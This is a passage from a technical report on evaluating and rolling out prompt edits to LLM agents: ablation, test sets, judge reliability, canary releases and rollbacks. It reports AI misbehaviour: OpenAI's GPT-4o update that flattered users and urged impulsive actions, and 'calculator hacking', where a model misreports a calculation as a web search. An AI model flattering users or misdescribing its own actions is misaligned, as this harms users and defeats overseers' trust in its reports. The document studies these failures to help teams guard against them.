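An ablation compares the full prompt with a copy that lacks one line, and the effects it finds depend on what it measures. Anthropic found the harm from its word limit only after it broadened its evaluations. Gloaguen and colleagues removed whole categories of instruction from generated files and found no strong effect on success. Their result for uv shows why an ablation should also record tool calls and cost, since a line can control which tools an agent uses without changing how many tasks it solves.

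This method can give misleading results when instructions are duplicated. Suppose the refund prompt and the payment tool's description both include an instruction to look up the order first. Removing either instruction may change nothing, because the other remains. If a developer concludes that both are useless and deletes them, the agent could stop looking up the order. Testing pairs of lines would reveal this, but a prompt with 50 lines has 1,225 pairs. A static check for repeated or contradictory text can narrow down which pairs to test.

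Removing a random half of the lines in each run, much as Yang and colleagues put each requirement in half of their prompts, takes fewer runs than removing one line at a time because every run provides evidence about every line. For a prompt with 50 lines, comparing n runs with each line to n runs without it takes about 2n runs in total, instead of 51n. The difference is smaller in practice because the other missing lines make the scores vary more. This design also measures a line's average effect in prompts that lack half their text, so the team should retest any important line in the full prompt.

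Ablation can only test lines that exist. It won't reveal that a prompt needs a rule it has never had.

### Test sets that grow with the prompt

Developers often judge an edit by reading a few outputs. In interviews reported in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026), one practitioner described relying on "more of a gut feeling", and another said that three developers had tried roughly 100 queries in an hour or two and then fixed the system prompt. The cases from such sessions are useful for later edits only if somebody saves them with the correct answers.

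Lee and Kahng built a system that saves them as part of editing:

1. A model reads the current prompt and writes inputs that the prompt might handle badly.
2. The user marks the wrong answers and gives a reason for each.
3. The system generates similar inputs, so that the user can see whether the reason applies more widely.
4. The system suggests a change to the prompt, which the user can edit or reject.
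5. The system runs the new prompt on every saved case and shows the old and new answers side by side.

In a study, 16 participants wrote content-moderation prompts with this system and with a plain editor, for up to ten minutes each. They built test sets averaging 14.2 cases with the full system, compared with 7.9 in the plain editor. About 52% of the cases they added with the full system exposed a wrong answer at some point, compared with 27% of those added in the plain editor.

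With the full system, their final prompts also agreed better with their own judgements of 20 comments they hadn't used while editing. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed violations and false alarms, was 0.69 with the full system and 0.56 with the plain editor. The growing test set may not explain all of this gain, because only the full system suggested prompt changes. The task involved single answers without tools, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for agents.

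A test set that grows this way covers failures that somebody has already noticed or that a model can predict from the prompt. It can also become too easy, because developers keep adjusting the prompt until it passes those cases. Keeping some cases out of the editing process, as Lee and Kahng did with their 20 comments, gives a fairer test. Participants' prompts were also longer with the full system, at 111 words compared with 81. If developers add a sentence for every failure, the prompt may eventually contain more instructions than the model can follow reliably.

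### Looking at groups of similar cases

An average can hide a large loss in one kind of case. Suppose that 80% of refund requests are simple and 20% are disputed. An edit raises accuracy on simple requests from 90% to 94% and lowers it on disputed ones from 80% to 64%:

before: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%

after: 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 64% = 88%

A team that already separates the two kinds will see the problem. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find useful groups of cases, called slices, when nobody knows where to divide the suite. The program reads the old version's logs and computes ten measures for each case, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing and how far it concentrated its edits in one file. A search algorithm then forms slices of cases in which the agent behaved similarly and mostly got the same result, pass or fail.

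After an edit, the team runs one to four cases from each slice on the new version. CASPER uses the changes in their results and logs to predict which slices have got worse, and ranks those first. The team can then run its remaining tests on the highest-ranked slices.

Muse and colleagues tested this on two real revisions to the prompt of mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source coding agent. They used the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and a model with 24 billion parameters.

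| Revision | Solved before | Solved after | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded submission rules and a renamed submission command | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls in place of commands written in a special text format | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The drop after the first revision is probably too large to be chance alone, given how much Bjarnason and colleagues found scores to vary on the same problems. The other revision raised the overall success rate by 24.6 points, but a fifth of the slices had more failures than before.

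CASPER found the worse slices sooner than a random order did. Each order was scored by the area under a curve showing the share of worse slices found as a tester works down the list. For the first revision, CASPER scored 0.54 to 0.60, depending on how many cases it sampled per slice, and random order scored 0.40. For the other revision, CASPER scored 0.54 to 0.61 and random order scored 0.43. The best scores required three or four cases per slice. Four per slice comes to 208 or 240 runs, almost half of the whole suite.

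Some slices may look worse only by chance. Muse and colleagues count any rise in a slice's failures as a regression, and the smallest slices have only five cases. They also form slices partly by whether the old version passed. A slice in which every case passed can only stay the same or get worse, so ordinary variation between runs will make some slices look worse even without an edit. Rerunning the old prompt and counting how many slices "regress" would show how large this effect is.

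The slices also group cases by how the agent worked rather than by subject. A developer who learns that performance on one slice has got worse may still have to read its cases to see what they have in common.

### Searching for differences that nobody predicted

All of these methods measure something the team chose in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model proposes differences between two versions and another tests whether they are real.

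The researchers first collect a varied set of prompts, group them by topic and send every prompt to both versions. For each group, a model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the versions differ. A second model then receives this description and a new answer on the same topic, without being told which version wrote it. It scores the answer from 0 to 100 according to which version it fits better. If the description is useful, answers from the two versions will tend to get different scores.

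The usual summary of this test is the AUC, the chance that a random answer from the new version scores higher than a random one from the old. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since the method tests many descriptions, Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k descriptions. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted descriptions should be false. The correction is less strict than Holm-Bonferroni and suits a search whose results a person will examine.

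Pope and colleagues tried the method on prompt changes, but only on large ones. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 36 personas, one at a time, by adding an instruction to the prompt. In every run, the method produced at least one correct description of the persona from questions about other subjects. On average, questions about 65% of those subjects revealed the persona. Their three tests on real changes all involved changes to the model itself.

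In one of those tests, the researchers edited ten facts in a small Llama model, including one about the capital of Albania. The open search found that the edited model often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. A conventional test of the model's yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

The method's results depend on the prompts used, however. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the method found no differences on questions about personality and values, but about ten differences on prompts that asked the model to complete factual sentences.

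It is also poorly suited to rare effects. Suppose that an edit causes an obvious change in a share r of answers and leaves the rest as they were. Even a perfect judge can then reach an AUC of only:

0.5 + r/2

If "without delay" makes the agent skip a lookup in 2% of cases, the AUC is 0.51. In the tests on real changes, the weakest descriptions that passed had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to an obvious change in 14% of answers. Pope and colleagues also compared single answers, but a skipped lookup might be visible only in the agent's tool calls. A team could give the two models whole trajectories to read, but Pope and colleagues did not test that.

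### What can a recorded run test?

Teams often have records of real failures, and replaying one seems an easy way to check that it won't happen again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. A developer can then rerun some of these steps with new code while the tool returns the recorded output for the rest.

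Chawla and Koul built six small incidents to test Chronicle, including a trade that was far too large, a deleted production file and a refund whose amount came from the order's ID number. The fix for the refund was a cap on the amount. To test the cap, Chronicle replays the model's recorded first output, a request for the excessive refund, and runs the new payment tool on it. The test passes if the tool rejects the request. In all six incidents, such tests failed on the old tool and passed on the repaired one.

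The researchers then introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools. Chronicle's tests caught 51 of them. A test that returned recorded output at every step caught none, because it never ran the tools. Of the 141 faults Chronicle's tests missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and the other 31 affected only details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. A test built from a single recording therefore checks for the failure that happened, but not for similar failures with other inputs.

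These tests can evaluate changes to code but not edits to a prompt, because a recorded model output shows only how the model responded to the old text. In the notation for trajectories, the recorded output y₁ is a draw from p(y₁ | h₁), but after the edit the agent draws from p(y₁ | h₁′), where h₁′ is the new input. A test that returns the old y₁ could still pass if the developer changed the prompt to "refund everyone". The same limit applies when Kohl and colleagues replace the model with prepared outputs to make their tests repeatable.

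The model must therefore run live from the first step whose input the edit changes. For a system prompt or a tool description, that is usually the first model call. If the edit affects only the body of a skill file that the agent opens at its sixth step, the first five steps can come from the record.

Recorded tool results stay useful for longer. An order lookup can return the stored order whenever the agent asks for the same one. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the record, the test needs a simulated tool or a safe copy of the real system. Chronicle stops with an error if the agent repeats a recorded step more or fewer times than before. The error is helpful after a code change, but after a prompt edit it may only mean that the agent completed the task in a different but equally good way.

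One compromise is to keep the recorded conversation up to an important decision, insert the new prompt and ask the model for its next step many times. This tests the decision without rerunning the whole task. But the conversation still contains the careful steps the agent took under the old prompt, and Xu and colleagues found that agents tend to copy what they did earlier. The test could therefore show the refund agent behaving well after a lookup it would have skipped under the new prompt.

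### How reliable are model-based judges?

Several of these methods use a model to judge answers, and the judge's mistakes can hide a real change or make it look as if there was one. A judge's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Yang and colleagues' validators nearly always agreed with a human, but the two judges in Huang and colleagues' tests often disagreed with each other.

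The effect of these mistakes is easy to calculate if they are equally common for both versions. Let v be the true share of answers that violate a requirement, s the chance that the judge flags a real violation, and f the chance that it flags a good answer. The share it flags is:

flagged = s × v + f × (1 − v)

If a judge catches a share s of violations and wrongly flags a share f of good answers, the measured difference in violation rate between two versions is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). With s at 80% and f at 10%, a true rise of 10 points looks like a rise of 7, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many runs as it would with a judge that made no errors.

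A judge's errors are a worse problem when their rate differs between versions of the prompt. Adding "without delay" to the prompt may shorten replies, and a judge biased toward longer ones might wrongly flag 5% of good replies under the old prompt and 10% under the new one. It would then report a loss of about 5 points where there was none, and more runs would make this false result look more certain.

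Pope and colleagues reduce this risk by hiding which version wrote each answer and by testing descriptions on answers that weren't used to create them. The judge they used to decide whether a description matched the persona agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Lee and Kahng give their judge the user's own labels as examples and let the user overrule it. Chronicle also includes a judge, but Chawla and Koul haven't tested its reliability.

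A team can measure s and f for its own judge by having a person label a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version produced each answer. The sample should include answers that the judge passed, because otherwise nobody will find the violations it missed. The judge is itself a model with a prompt, so its model snapshot and prompt should stay fixed during a comparison. If either changes, the team has to score the old answers again. A program is a better choice than a model judge wherever the record of tool calls can settle the question.

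### A test plan for two added words

Suppose the shop wants to test "without delay" before using it. The developer first lists what the edit should change, which is how quickly customers get a reply, and what should stay the same. The developer then bases the rest of the plan on that list.

The test set has 120 cases. Forty are simple refunds, 40 involve orders delivered close to the 30-day limit (half of them just outside it), and 40 are doubtful cases that the agent should pass to a colleague. Each case runs three times with each of the two prompts, alternating between them, for 720 runs in total. The model runs live, the lookup tool returns stored orders, and a simulated payment tool records payments without making them.

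| Measure | Scored by | Runs per prompt | What the shop wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | Program with the known answers | 360 | No loss |
| Order lookup before the decision | Program reading the tool calls | 360 | No loss |
| Doubtful case passed to a colleague | Program reading the tool calls | 120 | No loss |
| Reply says when the money will arrive | Judge, with a human check of a sample | 180 | No loss |
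| Time to reply and number of steps | Program | 360 | A faster reply |

Before the first run, the developer decides how large a loss would be unacceptable on each measure. If all runs were independent, about 280 per prompt would be enough to detect a fall in lookups from 99% to 95%. The 120 runs of doubtful cases would reliably detect only a fall from 95% to about 84% or lower, so the shop needs more doubtful cases if a smaller loss would matter. Repeated runs of the same case are not fully independent, so both figures somewhat overstate what the tests can detect.

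The developer also sets aside half of the cases to search for unexpected differences. One model reads pairs of trajectories from that half and proposes descriptions of how they differ, and another model tests those descriptions on the remaining cases.

Suppose correct decisions stay at 94% while lookups fall from 99% to 93%. The developer reads the runs without a lookup and finds that the agent relied on the delivery date in the customer's message. The decisions were still correct because the customers in these cases all gave true dates. The developer adds cases with false dates to the permanent test set and changes the line to "Reply promptly once you have checked the order". The developer then tests the new wording on cases that were not used to choose it.

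## How should a change of instructions be released, watched and withdrawn?

The refund agent's new line, "Reply promptly once you have checked the order", has passed tests with stored orders and a simulated payment tool. Those tests can't show how customers will respond to the new replies, or what the agent will do with requests unlike any in the test set. A staged release gives the new version to a few people first, so the team can learn these things while the old version is still easy to restore.

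| Stage | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a second person | Contradictions, missing exceptions, text sent to the wrong model | How a model will act on the text |
| Offline evaluation on every model served | Losses on requirements that the suite measures | Problems that nobody wrote a test for |
| Shadow run | Changed behaviour on real requests | Customers' reactions and the effects of real actions |
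| Canary release with a control group | Changes in common outcomes | Small changes in rare failures, and anything the team doesn't measure |
| Waiting period | Late complaints and disputes | Effects that take longer than the wait |
| Full release | Failures too rare to appear earlier | Which change caused them, since no control group remains |

### Before customers receive the change

A review protects customers only if a rejection stops the release. Jarmak contrasts an effective gate, which blocks a rejected change, with an advisory review, which records the rejection but lets the change go ahead. Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed an existing review process. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says a common problem with agents is that staff edit settings by hand in individual environments, so the version customers use drifts away from the one that passed the tests. A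 team can prevent both problems by letting only its release system write to the live prompt, and only after someone has approved the change.

The offline evaluation should cover every model that will receive the text, as Anthropic promised to do after it applied a word limit to three models. It should also test text and tools together. Copilot code review, GitHub's agent for checking proposed code changes, used to have its own tools for exploring code. *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* (GitHub, 2026) describes replacing them with the better-maintained tools of GitHub's command-line agent. The agent then did worse on GitHub's benchmarks, although the company had expected "a clean upgrade". GitHub reported that reviews cost about 20% less after it had also tuned the instructions.

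Comparing each version only with the one before it lets small losses add up. If a team accepts any edit that lowers the score by no more than 1 point, ten accepted edits could lower it by 10 points. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes using a fixed older version as the reference for abilities that must not get worse. If the team later adopts a newer version as its reference, it would first test that version against the old reference and add any loss it allows to a running total.

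In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of real requests, and the system records its outputs without returning them to users, as *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes. Logging the outputs is enough for a chatbot, but when an agent calls a tool, the harness must return a stored or simulated result. If the call went to the live tool, a customer could get two refunds.

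OpenAI uses a related method before releasing models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's response with one written by the new model. They used these responses to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

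Some predictions were much less accurate. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one.

For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools. A judge then saw one real run and one simulated run and tried to identify the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

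OpenAI used this procedure to test new models, but a team could also use it to test a new prompt on an unchanged model. However, if the new prompt leads the refund agent to ask a question it didn't ask before, the record contains no answer from the customer.

### The canary release and its control group

*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that no recorded set of requests fully matches live traffic, so the next stage is a canary release, in which a small share of real users get the new version.

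The team should compare these users with a control group that uses the old version at the same time, not with last month's figures. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, although prompt updates during that time may explain part of this. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) warns that traffic to other machine-learning systems can also shift during the comparison itself. A control group goes through the same holidays, outages and news events. It is best to assign each customer to one group at random, because a customer who switches between versions carries notes and expectations from one to the other.

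VS Code (2026), the team behind Microsoft's code editor, tested two edits to the system prompt that its coding agent uses with GPT-5.5. Both were meant to make the agent search less before it edits code. One edit added a short reminder, and the other restructured the instructions for editing and checking code. For two weeks, each edited prompt went to 25% of the traffic, and a control group of the same size kept the old prompt.

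| Measure | Short reminder | Restructured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code still in the file after 10 minutes | −0.37 points (p = 0.07) | −0.41 points (p = 0.049) |
| Generated code that reached a commit | −0.41 points (p = 0.32) | +0.57 points (p = 0.15) |
| Time to first edit, median | 2.0 seconds faster (p = 0.03) | 3.9 seconds faster (p < 0.001) |
| Time to first edit, 95th percentile | 8.0 seconds faster (p = 0.19) | 38.8 seconds faster (p < 0.001) |
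| Tool calls per request | 0.77 fewer (p = 0.009) | 2.04 fewer (p < 0.001) |

Both edits had looked promising offline, and the live test showed that the restructured prompt saved more time. The VS Code team made it the default despite the small drop in code that survived for 10 minutes. The drop may be chance, since it was barely significant and was one of 14 comparisons. But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no loss to a loss of about 0.8 points, and the team doesn't mention deciding in advance how large a loss it would accept. Survival also doesn't guarantee that the code is correct.

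The makers of the Cursor code editor use a similar measure, described in Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness*. They track how much of the agent's code remains in a project after fixed intervals. They also have a model read each user's next message, since a user who pastes in an error message is probably unhappy with the result and one who asks for the next feature is probably satisfied. The refund shop could likewise count how many customers write again about the same order.

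### How long does a canary release have to run?

Suppose that 2% of the refund agent's sessions fail and that the shop wants to detect a rise to 2.5%. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of sessions per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.025 × 0.975] / 0.005² ≈ 13,800

If each group gets 1,000 sessions a day, the test takes two weeks. If the canary group gets 10% of the traffic and the control group gets the other 90%, about 8,300 canary sessions are enough, because a larger control group adds less random variation. Both figures assume independent sessions, so the shop needs more sessions if the same customers keep returning.

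Few small businesses have that much traffic. A shop with 1,000 sessions a day would need about 12 weeks with a 10% canary, or four weeks with an even split. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. For this shop, that would be 50 to 200 sessions. Even with 200, the smallest rise the shop could reliably detect would be from 2% to about 7%.

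A short canary release can still catch a severe rise in failures. The shop could set a rule to withdraw the new version as soon as ten of the first 200 sessions have failed. The chance of withdrawal would be under 1% if the failure rate stayed at 2% and over 99% if it rose to 10%, but just over 25% if it only doubled to 4%.

The shop can check this limit after every session without causing extra false alarms, because the count of failures can only go up. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test does cause extra false alarms, so Lonkar recommends either fixed limits or statistical methods designed for repeated checking.

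Neither method helps much with rare but severe failures. If the old version pays the wrong person once in 10,000 sessions and the new one does so twice, the shop would expect one or two such payments in the control group and about three in the canary group during the two-week test. That is no evidence of a difference, and detecting the change reliably would take about 235,000 sessions per group.

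The shop should test for such failures directly. It can write several hundred cases in which someone tries to claim another customer's refund, and run them offline. In the live system, a program can compare the recipient with the buyer before every payment, block any mismatch and withdraw the new version after the first one. A failure this rare may happen by chance under either version, so the new version may not be to blame, but a false alarm only delays the change.

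Lonkar also suggests limiting what a canary version may do, for example by restricting its tools, number of calls or budget. If the agent can change records or start processes elsewhere, a shadow run or human approval of each action may be safer than letting it act alone.

### The waiting period

Some effects appear only after the sessions in the canary release have ended. A customer may not notice a missing refund until the next bank statement. Notes the agent writes under the new instructions may do no harm until it reads them the following week. Claude Code's lost-reasoning bug affected only people who returned to an idle session.

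During the waiting period, the team stops expanding the release and watches the customers who already have the new version. The wait should last at least as long as the slowest important outcome takes to appear. For the refund agent, this could be the time customers usually take to dispute a payment. Waiting only helps if someone checks the relevant outcome, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### How a sycophantic update passed OpenAI's tests

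On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The fault was in the model, which OpenAI had trained further, not in its written instructions.

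The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The update went through several kinds of testing before its release:

- Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
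- In small A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy.
- No evaluation used in release decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results, and it released the update. The company later called that decision "the wrong call".

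OpenAI did not announce its GPT‑4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

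The lessons about testing also apply to prompt edits, because offline evaluations and A/B tests score a system's output, whichever part of the system has changed. A new line in a prompt could make an agent more agreeable and raise its ratings too. OpenAI's Sunday patch is evidence that prompt text affects sycophancy. Edits tested separately can also interact when a team combines them, as the training changes apparently did.

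The ratings may also have been a poor check on this update, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and its A/B tests counted the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a test whether or not its answers were good for people. The same thing can happen with a prompt if a developer keeps editing it until users' ratings rise and then cites those ratings as proof that it works.

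OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its release evaluations, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes offer new models to volunteers first. If a tester at another company feels that something is wrong, the team could pause the release, ask for examples and turn them into a test.

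### What does a withdrawal have to restore?

To avoid putting old text back into an untested combination of parts, a team can release all the parts as one bundle with its own number. For the refund agent, the record might look like this:

```
Release 14
System prompt      version 3
Model              dated snapshot, reasoning effort: medium
Harness            2.8.1
Tools              order lookup 5, refund payment 9
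Memory format      4 (can also read 3)
Evaluation         run 212, passed on both models served
Written by         developer A
Approved by        developer B
Known good         release 12
```

Lonkar would also include feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), the rules that send traffic to each version, and the steps for converting data back to an older format. The memory format matters because an old harness may be unable to read notes that the new one saved.

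The record lists release 12 as the known good version, although release 13 is more recent. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends marking a known good version because the previous version may have been released only an hour earlier and not yet proved stable. A team should choose its fallback while everything is working, so that it doesn't have to search through old versions during an incident.

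Even a complete bundle leaves out data that the agent depends on. *AURA* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to diagnose faults in recommendation services. Its developers keep prompts in a versioned database and test them against past results before changing models. On one platform, the database of categories was wiped, and the system then sorted every user session into only two categories. Its prompt had restrictive instructions about categories, but the fix was to rebuild the category data.

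The team should also write down in advance what will trigger a withdrawal and who may order one. The refund shop could use these rules:

| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to pay someone other than the buyer | One | Payment tool blocks it and the release system withdraws the version |
| Failed sessions | Ten in the first 200 | Release system withdraws the version |
| Tool errors | Far above the control group's rate | Person on duty pauses the release and investigates |
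| Failure rate after two weeks | Significantly above the control group's | Team withdraws the version |
| Replies that a reviewer finds wrong in tone or judgement | One credible report | Team pauses the release and writes a test |

Comparing tool errors with the control group matters because an outage at the payment company affects both versions, and a rollback wouldn't fix the outage. Heule and Katz set separate baselines for each tool and model, since models make mistakes with tools at different rates. But they count any error their software can't classify as a bug, and set a fixed limit for those. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds unusual patterns of tool calls to the possible triggers, which could reveal missing order lookups before any customer complains.

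AWS recommends automating the rollback, aiming to finish it in under five minutes, and rehearsing it every quarter. A rehearsal may reveal, for example, that an older release uses a model the provider has since retired. The fault could also destroy the means of recovery. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data. The agent and its tools should therefore have no permission to change or delete stored releases.

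After the switch, the team still has to deal with three things that the new version leaves behind:

- **Open sessions.** If the fault is mild, customers can finish their conversations on the version they started with. If it is dangerous, the shop should stop those sessions and pass them to staff. Moving a conversation to another version is harder than it looks. When Cursor's users change models halfway through a conversation, the harness switches to that model's prompts and tools and tells it that it is taking over. Heule and Katz also tried starting the new model from a summary, but summaries can lose important details, so they generally advise staying with one model.
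- **Memories.** If every note carries the number of the release that wrote it, the shop can set aside the notes from release 14 without restoring an old snapshot of the whole memory.
- **Completed actions.** The same number in the record of each run lets the shop list every refund that release 14 approved, check them and correct the wrong ones.

These records also support audits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that the record of each run include any approvals and the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy. Lonkar would also record when the canary release started and ended, how many people received it, any alerts and the reason for a rollback. Such logs can contain customers' private data, so the shop has to restrict access to them and remove what it doesn't need.

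### Comparing two published procedures

AWS wrote its guidance for any team that runs agents on its cloud. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) covers settings such as clinical research, where a company may have to show an auditor why it accepted a change.

| | AWS | Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Recover quickly from a bad change | Show that a change is acceptable |
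| Before release | Store evaluation results with each version | Run a fixed set of tests after any change of model, prompt template or search method, or a major change of documents |
| Early live use | 5–10% of traffic | Shadow runs, then a limited release with stopping criteria set in advance |
| Responsibility | Record an author for each version | Separate the roles of developers, independent testers and domain experts |
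| Numerical targets | Restore in under five minutes, rehearse every quarter | None |

AWS and Zhou complement each other. AWS gives detailed advice on restoring an old version but less on what to test. Zhou is weaker on restoring but lists tests for factual errors, harmful advice, privacy, bias, stability and misuse. Zhou also asks organisations to decide beforehand which results will block a release, but leaves them to set the thresholds.

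Neither Zhou nor AWS offers evidence that teams following their advice have fewer failures. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations, and AWS gives no data to support its five-minute target. In the GPT-4o case, a five-minute rollback would have saved almost a day, but it would not have shortened the two days or so that OpenAI spent finding out that it needed to roll back.

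### Does this slow down small fixes too much?

Slow releases also have drawbacks. Suppose a shop has 10,000 sessions a day and a new prompt that lowers its failure rate from 2.5% to 2%. During a two-week canary release to 10% of traffic, the other 90% still gets the old prompt, which leads to about 630 failures that an immediate release would have prevented. If every edit takes two weeks to release, developers will also be tempted to combine several in one release, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a problem.

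Strict statistical guarantees can require even more test cases. Lonkar simulated a rule that accepts an edit only if the evidence for it holds up after allowing for a judge that may be too generous. With 5,000 test cases and another 5,000 for checking the judge, for each edit and measure, the rule accepted only 53% to 76% of edits that brought a large improvement. It accepted no harmful edits. When the judge was very generous, a simpler rule that made no such allowance accepted at least one harmful edit in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten edits. The scores were simulated, not taken from real agents, but few teams could gather that many cases for each edit.

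A lighter process for minor edits is therefore reasonable, but AWS and Zhou disagree about whether it should apply to prompts. AWS warns against treating prompt changes as low-risk because they involve no code. Zhou would let minor prompt changes pass with part of the test suite and some monitoring, and reserve the full set of tests for changes such as a new model provider. It is hard to know which changes are minor, because the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, as the two words "without delay" showed.

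A better guide is the worst thing the agent could do if the edit went wrong:

| Worst plausible result | Example | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance that is easy to put right | New greeting for an agent that only answers questions | Automatic tests on each model, then full release with monitoring |
| Wrong information or wasted work | New explanation of when refunds arrive, with payments still approved by staff | Full offline suite, a second reviewer and a canary release of a few days |
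| Lost money, leaked data or anything irreversible | New refund rule for an agent that pays customers itself | All stages, tests of rare cases, a named approver and a long canary release |

The team should choose the level before it sees any test results, as Lonkar recommends, because it may be inclined to skip the later stages after a good score. Even a new greeting belongs in the bottom row if the same agent can pay refunds, because the model reads the greeting and the refund rules together.

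Limits in code can move an agent to a higher row of the table. If the payment tool blocks any refund above the price of the order, and staff approve all large refunds, a bad edit to the instructions can do much less damage and the shop can release small fixes sooner. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time, without counting success at one type as evidence about another. The shop could let the agent pay small refunds first, while staff continue to approve large ones and changes of address.

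When a problem is urgent, the team can go back to the known good release without a new canary release, because it has already tested that bundle. It should still check that the tools and data match. A newly written patch, like the one OpenAI made to its system prompt on Sunday night, is untested. The team can release it after a short set of tests for severe failures, but should then put it through the stages it skipped or replace it with a version that has passed them.
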